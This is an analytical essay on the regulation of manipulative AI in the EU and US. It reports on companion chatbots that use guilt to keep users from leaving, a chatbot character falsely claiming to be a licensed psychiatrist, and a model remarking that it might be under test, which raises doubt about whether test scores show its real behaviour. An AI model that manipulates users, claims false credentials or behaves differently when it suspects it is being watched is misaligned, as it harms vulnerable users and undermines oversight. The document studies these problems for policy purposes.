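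Developers disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. OpenAI included it in the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. It removed the category in April 2025 and said it would instead address persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, with a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Two months later, Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for persuasion in 2025, but the company reported on sycophancy, deception and the encouragement of delusions when it released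 Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September.

Google's threshold concerns what a malicious customer could do with the model, and its researchers test for this with human participants. Anthropic's reports concern what the model does by itself in conversations where another AI model plays the user. Anthropic's approach is closer to the lonely subscriber's problem, although its simulated users don't experience loneliness.

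The Code should reduce the disagreement, at least within the EU. OpenAI signed it, so it must assess harmful manipulation and define tiers for it, whatever its own framework covers. This requirement is probably the Code's clearest effect on manipulation so far. Outsiders can hardly judge the result, because the company has to give the unredacted framework and the model report to the AI Office, not to the public.

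Competition could still weaken the tiers. Some frameworks contain clauses that let a company change its safety approach if a rival releases a riskier model. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, the AI Office insisted that companies use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The danger is greater for manipulation than for weapons, because a more flattering assistant may well attract customers in a way that help with building a bomb does not.

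### Time, real users and models that suspect a test

A DarkBench item ends after one reply, and even long simulated conversations fit a relationship into a few hours. The six-week trial of Replika described earlier found that the chatbot became more tolerant of violent fantasies over time. A developer could simulate those weeks by giving the model a long invented history with its user, but it would have to guess how the user changes, including how dependent they become, which is what it wants to find out.

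The tests also count what a model writes, not how it affects the reader. A reply can get a yes from every judge without influencing its reader. Under the Code, companies must therefore keep gathering information after release, for example through user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of conversations. At the July meeting, the AI Office discussed how this information could complement pre-release tests. For manipulation, it seems to be the main evidence, since only records of real conversations can show whether people who said goodbye were able to leave.

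Models may also behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model's output sometimes included remarks that it might be in a test. Such remarks do not prove that a model changes its conduct, but a good score could reflect its usual behaviour or only its behaviour in apparent tests. The Code requires companies to show that their tests fairly represent behaviour outside the laboratory. A company could do this by comparing a model's rate of guilt-inducing farewells in tests with the rate in a sample of real conversations. If the rate is much higher in real conversations, the AI Office should give the test little weight.

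### Reading emotions from faces and voices

The ban on emotion recognition at work raises a different measurement problem, because general-purpose models have acquired the regulated capability without anyone building a product for it. *Evaluating the Performance of General Purpose Large Language Models in Identifying Human Facial Emotions* (Nelson, Winbush and colleagues, 2025) tested three such models on a standard set of photographs of actors. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 matched or exceeded human performance in naming the expressions, but all three models often misread fear.

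Results for voices were weaker. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni, a 2025 model that accepts sound, pictures and text, identified the emotion in 57% of clips from a common test based on the television series *Friends*. The test has seven categories, but almost half of the clips are neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 48%. Newer models may well do better.

Both tests have a more basic limitation, which is that neither measures what anyone felt. The right answer for a photograph is the emotion the actor was told to pose, and for a television clip it is what annotators thought the character felt. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, reviews the research on how facial expressions relate to emotions and supports the doubts that members of the European Parliament raised when they drafted the ban. Barrett has summarised the evidence on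 anger by saying that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry. People also scowl when they concentrate, so a model that recognised every scowl and labelled it as anger would still miss most angry employees and mislabel some who were concentrating.

This problem is worse when the emotion is rare. Suppose staff at a hypothetical call centre are angry in 5% of their calls, and a system flags 80% of those calls but also 10% of the others. In 1,000 calls, it would flag 40 angry ones and 95 others, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong.

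Better models would not remove the case for the ban. One argument for it is that employers will judge people on false evidence if the inferences are wrong. That argument weakens as AI improves, but a second one grows stronger, because accurate inferences let employers learn something that their staff have good reason to keep private. Legislators who rely mainly on scientific doubt may therefore find their reasons outdated while the ban is still in force.

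The more immediate difficulty is that the capability is hard to leave out. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4o in 2024, it presented processing sound directly as an improvement over transcribing it, which loses the speaker's tone. Google has since offered developers a setting that lets Gemini adapt its replies to a speaker's tone. Such an assistant may answer a tense voice more gently without ever producing a label such as "angry", and the product's description does not show whether it has inferred an emotion.

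A tester could check whether a voice assistant reacts to a speaker's tone by having actors say the same sentences in calm and tense voices and comparing the replies. Many good assistants would presumably react to it. If that reaction were enough to make it illegal to sell a product to employers, the ban would remove ordinary voice assistants from offices, including those that only book meeting rooms. Otherwise, whether the ban applied would depend on what the employer asks for, what the assistant records and who sees it.

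The second reading is more workable and close to the Commission's acceptance of contractual exclusions for general-purpose systems, but it changes how authorities must enforce the ban. When emotion recognition was a separate product, an inspector could look for it on an invoice. Now an employer can get it by asking an assistant the company already owns which of yesterday's callers sounded fed up with their supervisor. A provider can make this harder by training the model to refuse such requests at work, or by selling employers a version that converts speech to text first. Converting speech to text is more reliable because the model never receives the tone of voice, but it also makes a voice assistant less pleasant to use.

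## Enforcement in Europe: AI Act bans, consumer law and data protection

An employer who asks a voice assistant which employees sounded fed up probably breaks the AI Act, but has so far had little reason to fear a fine. The Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have had the power to punish breaches since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any enforcement or other regulatory action under them. None seems to have been announced since. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) gave the name "first enforcement test" to the inquiry into AI agents that had broken into other organisations' computers, which concerns the duties of model makers rather than the bans.

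The European Commission may know more than the public about enforcement of the AI Act's bans. National authorities must report to it every year on the prohibited practices they have come across and the measures they have taken, and governments must report their fines. But the Act doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

### Late and divided authorities

For the first six months, the bans had no enforcers. The Commission pointed out in its guidelines that people could still ask a national court for an injunction, but few employees would sue their employer over an untested law. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to appoint authorities, and several, including Germany, missed the deadline. Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters, published its implementing bill only on 4 February 2026 and planned to set up its AI office by August 2026.

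Governments have also divided enforcement of the bans among several regulators. In France, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, the data protection authority CNIL enforces the ban on emotion recognition, while the audiovisual regulator and the consumer protection directorate share enforcement of the bans on manipulation and exploitation. The Irish bill assigns emotion recognition at work to the Workplace Relations Commission, financial services to the central bank, and parts of the remaining bans to the media regulator and the data protection authority. This gives each ban to regulators who know the setting. But if a software firm sells one assistant as both a staff coach and a sales agent, complaints about it will go to different regulators, who may not notice that the complaints have a common cause.

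Products withdrawn because of the bans are hard to find. The best-known withdrawals of emotion recognition came before the bans took effect. HireVue, an American company that sells video job interviews, announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire the emotion feature of its face-analysis service, partly because experts disagree on what an emotion is. The coming law may also have influenced Microsoft's decision.

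### What zero cases can mean

The lack of cases could mean that companies obey the bans, but it could also mean that nobody has looked, that the bans cover too little, or that cases take a long time. Slow procedure explains the lack of fines better than the lack of orders. Italy's data protection authority took 27 months to get from its first order against the companion app Replika to a fine. At that pace, an AI Act authority that opened a case in August 2025 would announce its fine in November 2027. But the Italian authority blocked Replika at the start, and authorities under the AI Act can also order provisional measures.

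A record of inspections would show whether a lack of cases under the emotion-recognition ban reflects deterrence or inactive authorities. Without inspections, an authority cannot rule out any level of use. Suppose a labour inspectorate visits 100 randomly chosen call centres and finds no banned software. If 3% of all call centres used it, the chance of finding none would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so the inspectorate could be fairly confident that the true share is below 3%. If inspectors recognised the software only half the time, which is plausible when the function is built into a general assistant, the same result would rule out only shares above about 6%.

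If a vendor switched off emotion scores for European employers in early 2025 but kept selling them to American ones, the timing and geography would make the ban the obvious explanation.

The manipulation ban needs different evidence, because inspectors cannot identify a violation just by checking whether a function exists. Researchers could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test of how apps respond to farewells, using European and American accounts, and compare the rates of manipulative replies. The first audit leaves little doubt that the conduct occurs, but an authority that reads the Act's harm condition strictly may have looked at such apps and decided it had no case.

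### The general clause, element by element

Consumer law demands less proof, as the elements of the general clause in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive show.

*Professional diligence* is the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect from a trader, measured by honest market practice or good faith. The standard is objective, so nobody has to prove what the trader intended. A retailer may fall short by using an AI sales agent without checking what it tells customers. The standard is weak for AI companions because there is hardly any settled honest practice to measure them against.

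The *average consumer* is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair such a person's decisions. If a practice is likely to affect only a clearly identifiable group that is vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could foresee this, the authority judges the practice by its effect on an average member of that group.

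A *transactional decision* includes whether to buy, on what terms, and whether to keep a product or exercise a contractual right. The Court has extended it to the decision to enter a shop. The Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, which does not bind courts, also includes the decision to keep using a service. That would cover a subscriber whose AI companion talks him out of leaving.

A practice need only be *likely* to distort such a decision. The law firm Heuking (2026) reports that on 5 February 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Bamberg ruled against a seller that had promoted ticket insurance during the ordering process with slanted wording, repeated prompts and a misleadingly labelled button for declining. The combination broke German unfair-competition law and the Digital Services Act, although highlighting the offer in colour would not have been enough by itself. The seller had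 not used AI, but its methods closely resemble those of the retailer's assistant that pushes a protection plan. None of the provisions required proof that any buyer had suffered significant harm.

| What an authority must show | AI Act ban on manipulation | General clause of consumer law | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Lack of professional diligence | For example, use of personal data without a valid legal basis or proper notice |
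| Effect on choice | An impaired and altered decision, as the practice's aim or effect | Likely distortion of a transactional decision | None |
| Harm | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | None | None |
| Who is protected | Anyone | Consumers | Anyone whose data the firm uses |
| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | In coordinated cross-border cases, at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

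The difference matters for evidence such as Sabour and colleagues' study, which shows an effect on customers as a group but not on any particular customer. Such evidence can suffice under the general clause, where a likely effect on the average consumer is enough. The directive also lets authorities require traders to substantiate factual claims. If a retailer's assistant says that one washing machine is left, authorities can make the retailer produce its stock records.

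A lighter burden has not led to many cases about manipulative design. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the digital-rights network EDRi, concedes that existing law often prohibits deceptive design already, but says that making regulators establish unfairness through complex assessments has not stopped it from spreading. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also find the directive weak in digital settings and note that its enforcement is scattered among national authorities.

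### Italy's consumer case against DeepSeek

Italy has taken the clearest consumer-law action against a general-purpose chatbot. In June 2025 the AGCM, the competition authority that also enforces consumer law, opened proceedings against the Chinese company DeepSeek because it suspected that DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its assistant's answers could contain invented facts. The company offered to make its warnings more prominent and show them in Italian. In January 2026 the authority announced that it had accepted binding commitments and closed the case without a fine.

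The AGCM relied on the rules against misleading omissions, which are separate from the general clause, and did not accuse DeepSeek of manipulation. It still got DeepSeek to change a general-purpose assistant within about seven months, without having to decide what the assistant was for. The same conduct might have gone unpunished under the AI Act, because the Commission accepts that invented facts can fall outside the ban on manipulation. However, the remedy was modest, and a similar warning would do little for someone attached to an AI companion.

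### Replika in Italy

Data protection law has produced the strongest European measures against an AI companion. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy. It cited risks to children and to emotionally fragile people. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not verify their age, and in press tests it had sent sexual replies to users who appeared to be minors. The Garante also found that a contract could not be the legal basis for using children's data, because children cannot enter into such a contract under Italian law.

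In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block on condition that Luka improve its privacy notices and age checks. It continued its investigation and on 19 May 2025 announced a fine of €5 million. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC list three main failings: no identified legal basis for the processing, an inadequate privacy policy and insufficient age verification. The Garante considered the newer age check still deficient and opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained the model behind Replika.

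Luka also removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023, the month of the block. The Garante had not ordered this, and the company may have had other reasons. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) describes how some users reacted as if they had lost a partner, with mourning and worsening mental health. The company then reversed course. An authority that makes a companion change overnight can therefore hurt the people it wants to protect. This is a reason to act before users become attached, or to phase changes in, rather than to leave such products alone.

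In tests that the law clinic and BEUC ran in the winter after the fine, Replika shut out users who admitted to being under 18, but it still turned a friendship into a romance and used the romance to sell subscriptions. The results suggest that the case did not cover this design, since Luka could satisfy every demand about notices, legal basis and age without changing it.

### The Hungarian bank that analysed its callers' emotions

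The second case concerned Budapest Bank, which recorded its customer-service calls and used AI software to search them for keywords and signs of emotion. The software ranked the calls, and staff used the ranking to decide which dissatisfied customers to call back first. The bank wanted to prevent complaints, keep its customers and make its staff more efficient.

On 8 February 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, the NAIH, fined the bank 250 million forints (about €670,000), its highest fine up to then. The bank had relied on its "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires a company to weigh its own aims against the rights of the people concerned. The NAIH found that the bank had established only that the analysis served its purposes and had not properly weighed those rights. For years the bank had also failed to tell callers about the voice analysis or let them object. In its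 own assessment, the bank had classed the processing as high-risk but offered no real solution.

The authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions and to respect callers' rights to be informed and to object. It stressed that only freely given, informed consent could justify this kind of analysis. Within two months the bank had merged into another bank, MKB, so it is difficult to trace how the decision affected its later practice.

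### What data protection can reach without a product ban

The Hungarian decision protected customers, whom the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover. The GDPR covers both customers and employees, and it also applies to emotions inferred from typed messages. An employer who replaces a voice-based coaching tool with a text-based one therefore avoids the ban but must still comply with the GDPR.

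The GDPR usually sets conditions on a practice rather than prohibiting it. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that authorities have found "fixable infractions" in emotion recognition, which suggests that such systems can be lawful once the operator meets the conditions. A bank could analyse callers who consent, provided that the others get the same service. An employer could hardly rely on consent, since employees are rarely free to refuse, but lawyers could still argue for years about the employer's legitimate interests. The AI Act's workplace ban removes that argument. Its main advantage over the GDPR is therefore speed and certainty in one setting, rather than reaching conduct that was previously lawful everywhere.

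The limits were different in the Replika case. The Garante could shut down the entire service in one country, which for a few months had much the same effect as a product ban, but its lasting demands concerned data and age. A companion chatbot can limit its data use, give proper notice and obtain valid consent, and still plead with its user not to leave. The GDPR's fairness principle might cover such pleading, but the Replika fine was not based on that argument.

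### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, re-enact most of its substance and add nearly twenty new obligations for digital trade. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions, and the rules would apply 12 months after entry into force, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Companies would have to comply from about July 2028 if negotiations moved as fast as those on the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, or from early 2031 if they moved at the pace of the AI Act itself.

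Several provisions would matter for AI assistants:

- Article 3 confirms that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, which would turn the Commission's existing guidance into law.
- Article 10 forbids every trader, and not just online platforms, to design or operate an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.
- A new blacklist names ten dark patterns that are always unfair, and the Commission could add to it without a full legislative procedure.
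- Article 17 requires an off switch for features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use, including "certain AI interactions" in Domínguez de Olazábal's summary.
- The Commission could itself pursue widespread cross-border infringements, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The blacklist contains precise rules, which Kaplow's reasoning supports for tricks that recur in much the same form. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* describes a leaked draft that listed false claims about availability, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and constant pressure to change a decision already made. The ban on false availability claims would settle the washing machine case without proof that the claim affected customers. The ban on constant pressure might cover a companion that repeatedly begs its user to stay, because under Article 3 leaving would arguably be a decision already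 made. It would probably not cover the hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say, which kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. The Commission could add that hint later, but it would have to word the ban so that it does not also forbid a harmless question.

It is uncertain whether lonely adults would count as vulnerable. The proposal extends the test beyond infirmity, age and credulity to "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances. A recent bereavement would presumably qualify. Ordinary loneliness, which many companion apps are sold to relieve, may not be grave enough.

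### Whether companion design belongs in it

The case for including companions rests largely on how companies earn money. Goutbeek notes that OpenAI announced advertising on ChatGPT's free tier in January 2026, which gives it a reason to value users' time and intimate disclosures. Attachment also makes it harder to switch to a competitor. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, attached users protested, and the company brought the model back within days. Goutbeek also cites a trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased attachment, while people assigned to heavier use wanted more of it but did not feel measurably better.

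Consumer law seems the right place for such rules because it applies regardless of a product's label. Goutbeek rejects regulation by intended use or product category because many people who come to rely on an assistant emotionally began by using it for work. In *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026), the German organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie finds that general assistants share, in weaker form, the design features that create attachment to companion apps: human-like presentation, simulated emotion, lasting memory and constant availability.

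ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that receives money from the industry, objects that "addictive design" is a made-up category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that a definition based on "excessive" use could cover books and television. The point about definitions is fair, since the proposal gives no obvious measure of how much use is too much. But a consumer rule does not need a medical diagnosis, and a user who says goodbye to a chatbot has already decided how much use is enough.

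The more serious problem is that an off switch may not suit AI companions. It works for autoplay, which is a separate function, but a companion's warmth, memory and attempts to keep users from leaving may all come from one model. The provider could comply by offering a plain mode that lonely users never choose. The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off by default for everyone but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal expects a repeat of cookie banners, and warns that companies may use the switch as a defence when accused of manipulation. The proposal leaves much of the protection of children to the separate KIDS Act. Adults would have to rely on the off switch and the general rules.

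Before the proposal appeared, experts had suggested other ways to write the duty. CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) recommended that "fairness by design" guide the interpretation of professional diligence without becoming a separate duty. DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) went further and proposed that legislation state that exploiting a consumer's digital vulnerability breaches professional diligence. That wording would suit companions better than an off switch, because it would apply to the companion's behaviour even if the user changed no settings.

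Any of these rules would still depend on somebody observing private conversations. Goutbeek therefore proposes independent ratings of companion design, modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes the results. He also notes that a clinical study of a chatbot's psychological harms would cause the chatbot to be classed as a medical device. This discourages the research that regulators need, and legislators could remove the obstacle.

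## Consumer-protection cases in the United States

American authorities have used general clauses against manipulative design for more than a decade and have obtained far larger sums than European authorities have. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it nationally, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Like the EU's general clause, these laws apply equally to ChatGPT and Replika.

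### Deception and unfairness

Deception has three elements. First, the company must make a representation, leave something out or follow a practice that is likely to mislead consumers, according to the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception. Second, it must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If the company addresses a particular group, such as children, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group. Third, the representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers do or decide (FTC, 2016). The FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

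A practice can be unfair without involving a false statement. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, it must cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A small loss to many people can be substantial, but emotional harm alone ordinarily is not.

The test is this strict because the FTC once overreached. In the 1970s it used its unfairness power against whatever it thought violated public policy, and Congress objected. The FTC then committed to weighing harms against benefits, and Congress wrote that test into the statute in 1994. Even so, the FTC almost entirely avoided unfairness cases in the 1990s. An agency that loses political support can therefore stop using a general clause even if the wording doesn't change.

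State laws often follow the same tests, and some add to them. Florida's, for example, also forbids unconscionable practices. A state can usually seek civil penalties for a first offence, but the FTC generally cannot if a company has broken only the general clause. Many states also let customers sue.

Under the unfairness test, the FTC must prove more than an authority using the EU's general clause. If the retailer's assistant sold thousands of people a ten-dollar plan they didn't need, the FTC could add the small losses together, but it would have to show that customers could not reasonably have avoided them, which the EU's clause does not require.

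### A chatbot that uses guilt to stop a user leaving

When the companion in the earlier example tells its subscriber that it will be miserable without him, it implies that the software has feelings. To prove deception, an authority would have to show that a reasonable user is likely to believe this, but most adults know they are talking to software. The authority's case would be stronger if the company marketed the chatbot to children. Materiality would be easier to prove, since such pleas kept people talking in the experiment on chatbots that resist goodbyes.

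The company's advertising may be easier to challenge. If the company advertises a companion that cares about its users' well-being but has instructed it to keep them from leaving, an authority can use the instruction to show that the advertisement is misleading. But the company could then stop making that claim and still have the companion use guilt to keep users from leaving.

An unfairness claim addresses the guilt itself, but injury is hard to prove. A minute of extra conversation and some sadness probably do not count as injury, but financial loss does. If the chatbot persuaded 50,000 subscribers a year to pay for one more month at $10, they would lose $500,000 in total. Damage to health would also count, but the authority would have to prove that the chatbot caused it.

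The company would reply that anyone can avoid the injury by closing the app, as most users do. But the 1980 statement directs unfairness cases at sellers who create or exploit "an obstacle to the free exercise of consumer decisionmaking", and it mentions undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. The argument that a companion app does this is plausible for a man who has confided in his companion for a year, but weak for someone on his first evening.

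The authority must then weigh the injury against the benefits, and the result depends on which benefits count. In a 2014 case about children's purchases in Apple's app store, the FTC's commissioners disagreed about what to include in this comparison. The question matters even more for a general-purpose assistant, because guilt-inducing farewells have few benefits of their own but the assistant as a whole may have enormous ones. Comparing the injury only with the benefits of the farewells seems right, because the company could remove them and keep the rest of the assistant.

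Both tests therefore fit a chatbot that obstructs the cancellation of a paid subscription better than one that costs its user an hour's sleep.

### Epic Games and Amazon Prime

The best-known earlier cases on manipulative design concerned money too. In December 2022 the FTC announced that Epic Games, the maker of the video game *Fortnite*, would pay $245 million in refunds. The agency alleged that a confusing arrangement of buttons led players to buy items by accident, for example while they were trying to wake the game from sleep mode or to preview an item. It also alleged that children could spend their parents' money without approval, and that Epic locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges. More than a million users had complained. (Epic paid another $275 million over children's privacy in a separate case.)

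The final order, from March 2023, forbids Epic from charging people through dark patterns or without their affirmative consent, and from locking customers out for disputing a charge. The company settled, so no court found that it had broken the law. Epic complained that "the laws have not changed, but their application has evolved", which is a fair description of how a legal standard works. The refunds covered conduct from January 2017 onward, but the FTC did not send the first ones until December 2024.

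The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, its subscription for delivery and video. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent and had made subscribers click through several pages of offers and warnings to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The agency relied on the FTC Act's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on a more specific 2010 statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act. The 2010 act requires online sellers that renew subscriptions automatically to disclose the terms before taking billing details, obtain express consent and offer a simple way to cancel.

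On 17 September 2025 the judge found that Amazon had broken the statute by taking customers' billing details before disclosing the terms. The remaining claims went to trial, and Amazon settled within days for $2.5 billion, made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had always followed the law. Amazon must now offer a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. It may no longer make customers decline by clicking a sentence such as "No, I don't want Free Shipping".

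That sentence is a mild written version of the guilt-tripping that a companion chatbot uses, so the FTC has already obtained an order against a simple form of the tactic. But in both cases investigators could examine a fixed screen and count the charges that followed. A chatbot can word its appeal differently for each user, and the appeal might not lead to an immediate charge. The penalty against Amazon also came from the precise statute, so the case is only partial evidence that the general clause works.

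### How Rite Aid's careless conduct led to a ban

A conduct case can end in a product ban on one firm. Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that the system had produced thousands of false matches, leading staff to follow customers, search them or call the police. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had failed to test the system's accuracy, keep out poor-quality photographs or train its staff properly.

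The FTC brought these complaints about carelessness under the unfairness test, but the remedy did more than require better care. Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, however well it might run the system. It also had to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had developed from them. To use other automated biometric surveillance, or to return to facial recognition after the ban, it would need a programme of tests and safeguards. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had ended what it called a pilot programme before the investigation began.

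A ban on one company has an advantage over a general ban because it leaves careful users of the technology alone. But other pharmacies could keep using the same software, and the ban came after Rite Aid's wrongful accusations had already harmed customers. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the ban could protect customers for little more than a year and a half.

In 2024 the FTC imposed a similar remedy on another AI tool, the writing assistant Rytr, ordering it to stop offering any service for generating reviews because customers could use it to produce fake ones. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside. The law had not changed in between, so the two decisions give a company that sells a general-purpose assistant little guidance on what the law requires.

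### The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots

On 11 September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they make money from engagement, design their characters, test for harm and enforce age limits. The orders covered companies whose chatbots are general assistants as well as those that sell chatbots as companions.

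The FTC used its power to study an industry without accusing anyone. Earlier that year, it had referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice. Neither step is publicly known to have led to a case.

### Private cases on free speech and product liability

Private suits have gone further in court than those brought by the federal government. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after months of conversations with its chatbots. She alleged that the company designed the chatbots to foster dependence and failed to warn of the danger. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company and its founders.

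The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing partly that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She allowed Character Technologies to invoke its users' rights, but was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. A later court could still decide that the output is constitutionally protected speech.

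Conway also treated the app as a product for Garcia's product-liability claims, so far as these concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it. This distinction matters for manipulation because having a chatbot recognise a goodbye and respond with a plea to stay is a design choice, even though a company would call the words of the plea expression. Garcia's lawyers could challenge that kind of choice without asking a judge to censor particular sentences.

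Product liability can also apply further up the supply chain than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Conway allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because Garcia had alleged that Google was substantially involved in integrating its models into the app. If other courts follow this reasoning, the maker of a general-purpose model could be liable for a companion that another firm sells, at least if the maker helped build the companion. A company that only licenses its model to unrelated firms would be harder to hold liable.

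Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case, according to an Associated Press story in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). The settlement means no higher court will review these rulings, and it leaves undecided whether the chatbot caused the boy's death. Rulings at such an early stage do not bind other judges.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in the best-known private case against a general assistant. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with their son and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death, saying that he had misused ChatGPT and got around its safeguards, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times. Raine first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, so a rule limited to companion products might not have covered his case.

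Companies also raise the free-speech defence in state cases. The Kentucky Attorney General sued TikTok in October 2024, and the company argued that the state was trying to regulate speech. It also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. In February 2026, the court refused to dismiss the case. Section 230 seems a weaker defence for a chatbot company, because its own model writes the replies.

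### The states against Character.AI

In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies. Route Fifty's *Kentucky attorney general's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026) reports that the state accused the company of preying on "children's inability to distinguish between real and artificial" friends. The state asked the court to forbid deceptive or unfair practices in the design and promotion of Character.AI. It also alleged that the chatbot is a defective product and that the company trained its model on children's data without disclosing this, according to Law360's *Kentucky AG's lawsuit over chatbot safety*.

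Kentucky's combination of claims gives it several ways to win. It could prove deception from the company's advertising even if it failed to prove that the design was defective. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* predicts that other states will adapt the same theories to their own laws.

Pennsylvania sued Character AI in May 2026 on narrower grounds, under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a licence to pose as a licensed medical professional (Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character AI Over Fake Medical Claim*). A chatbot character called Emilie allegedly told an investigator posing as a patient with depression that she was licensed to practise psychiatry in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom (Insurance Journal's *Pennsylvania Sues Character AI, Says Chatbot Poses as Doctors*, 2026). The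 state does not need to show that a patient suffered, and if the allegation is true, it can prove the statement with one transcript.

Character Technologies replied that it prominently warns users not to rely on its characters for professional advice, according to News From The States. The warning might help the company against an allegation of deception, since a reasonable adult may believe it rather than the character. It seems less relevant to a statute that forbids the false claim itself.

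Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that their investigation had identified potential violations of consumer and privacy law, though these are not findings. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that the company's recent limits on use by minors are voluntary, so a buyer could reverse them.

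Lawsuits protect consumers much less when a company goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy suspends most private suits, and although states can still enforce their consumer laws, they may struggle to collect any money. A company's voluntary promise may also end when the business is sold, whereas a statute binds the new owner.

The dispute then turned to the planned sale of users' conversations. The company held data from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general objected that the plan did not require a buyer to honour the existing privacy policy or let users delete their data before the transfer. They had already persuaded the court to order the appointment of an independent ombudsman to examine how the sale would affect privacy, according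 to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026).

On 2 December the company announced that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million. The buyer plans to keep the service running. It will not receive the accounts of users under 18, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

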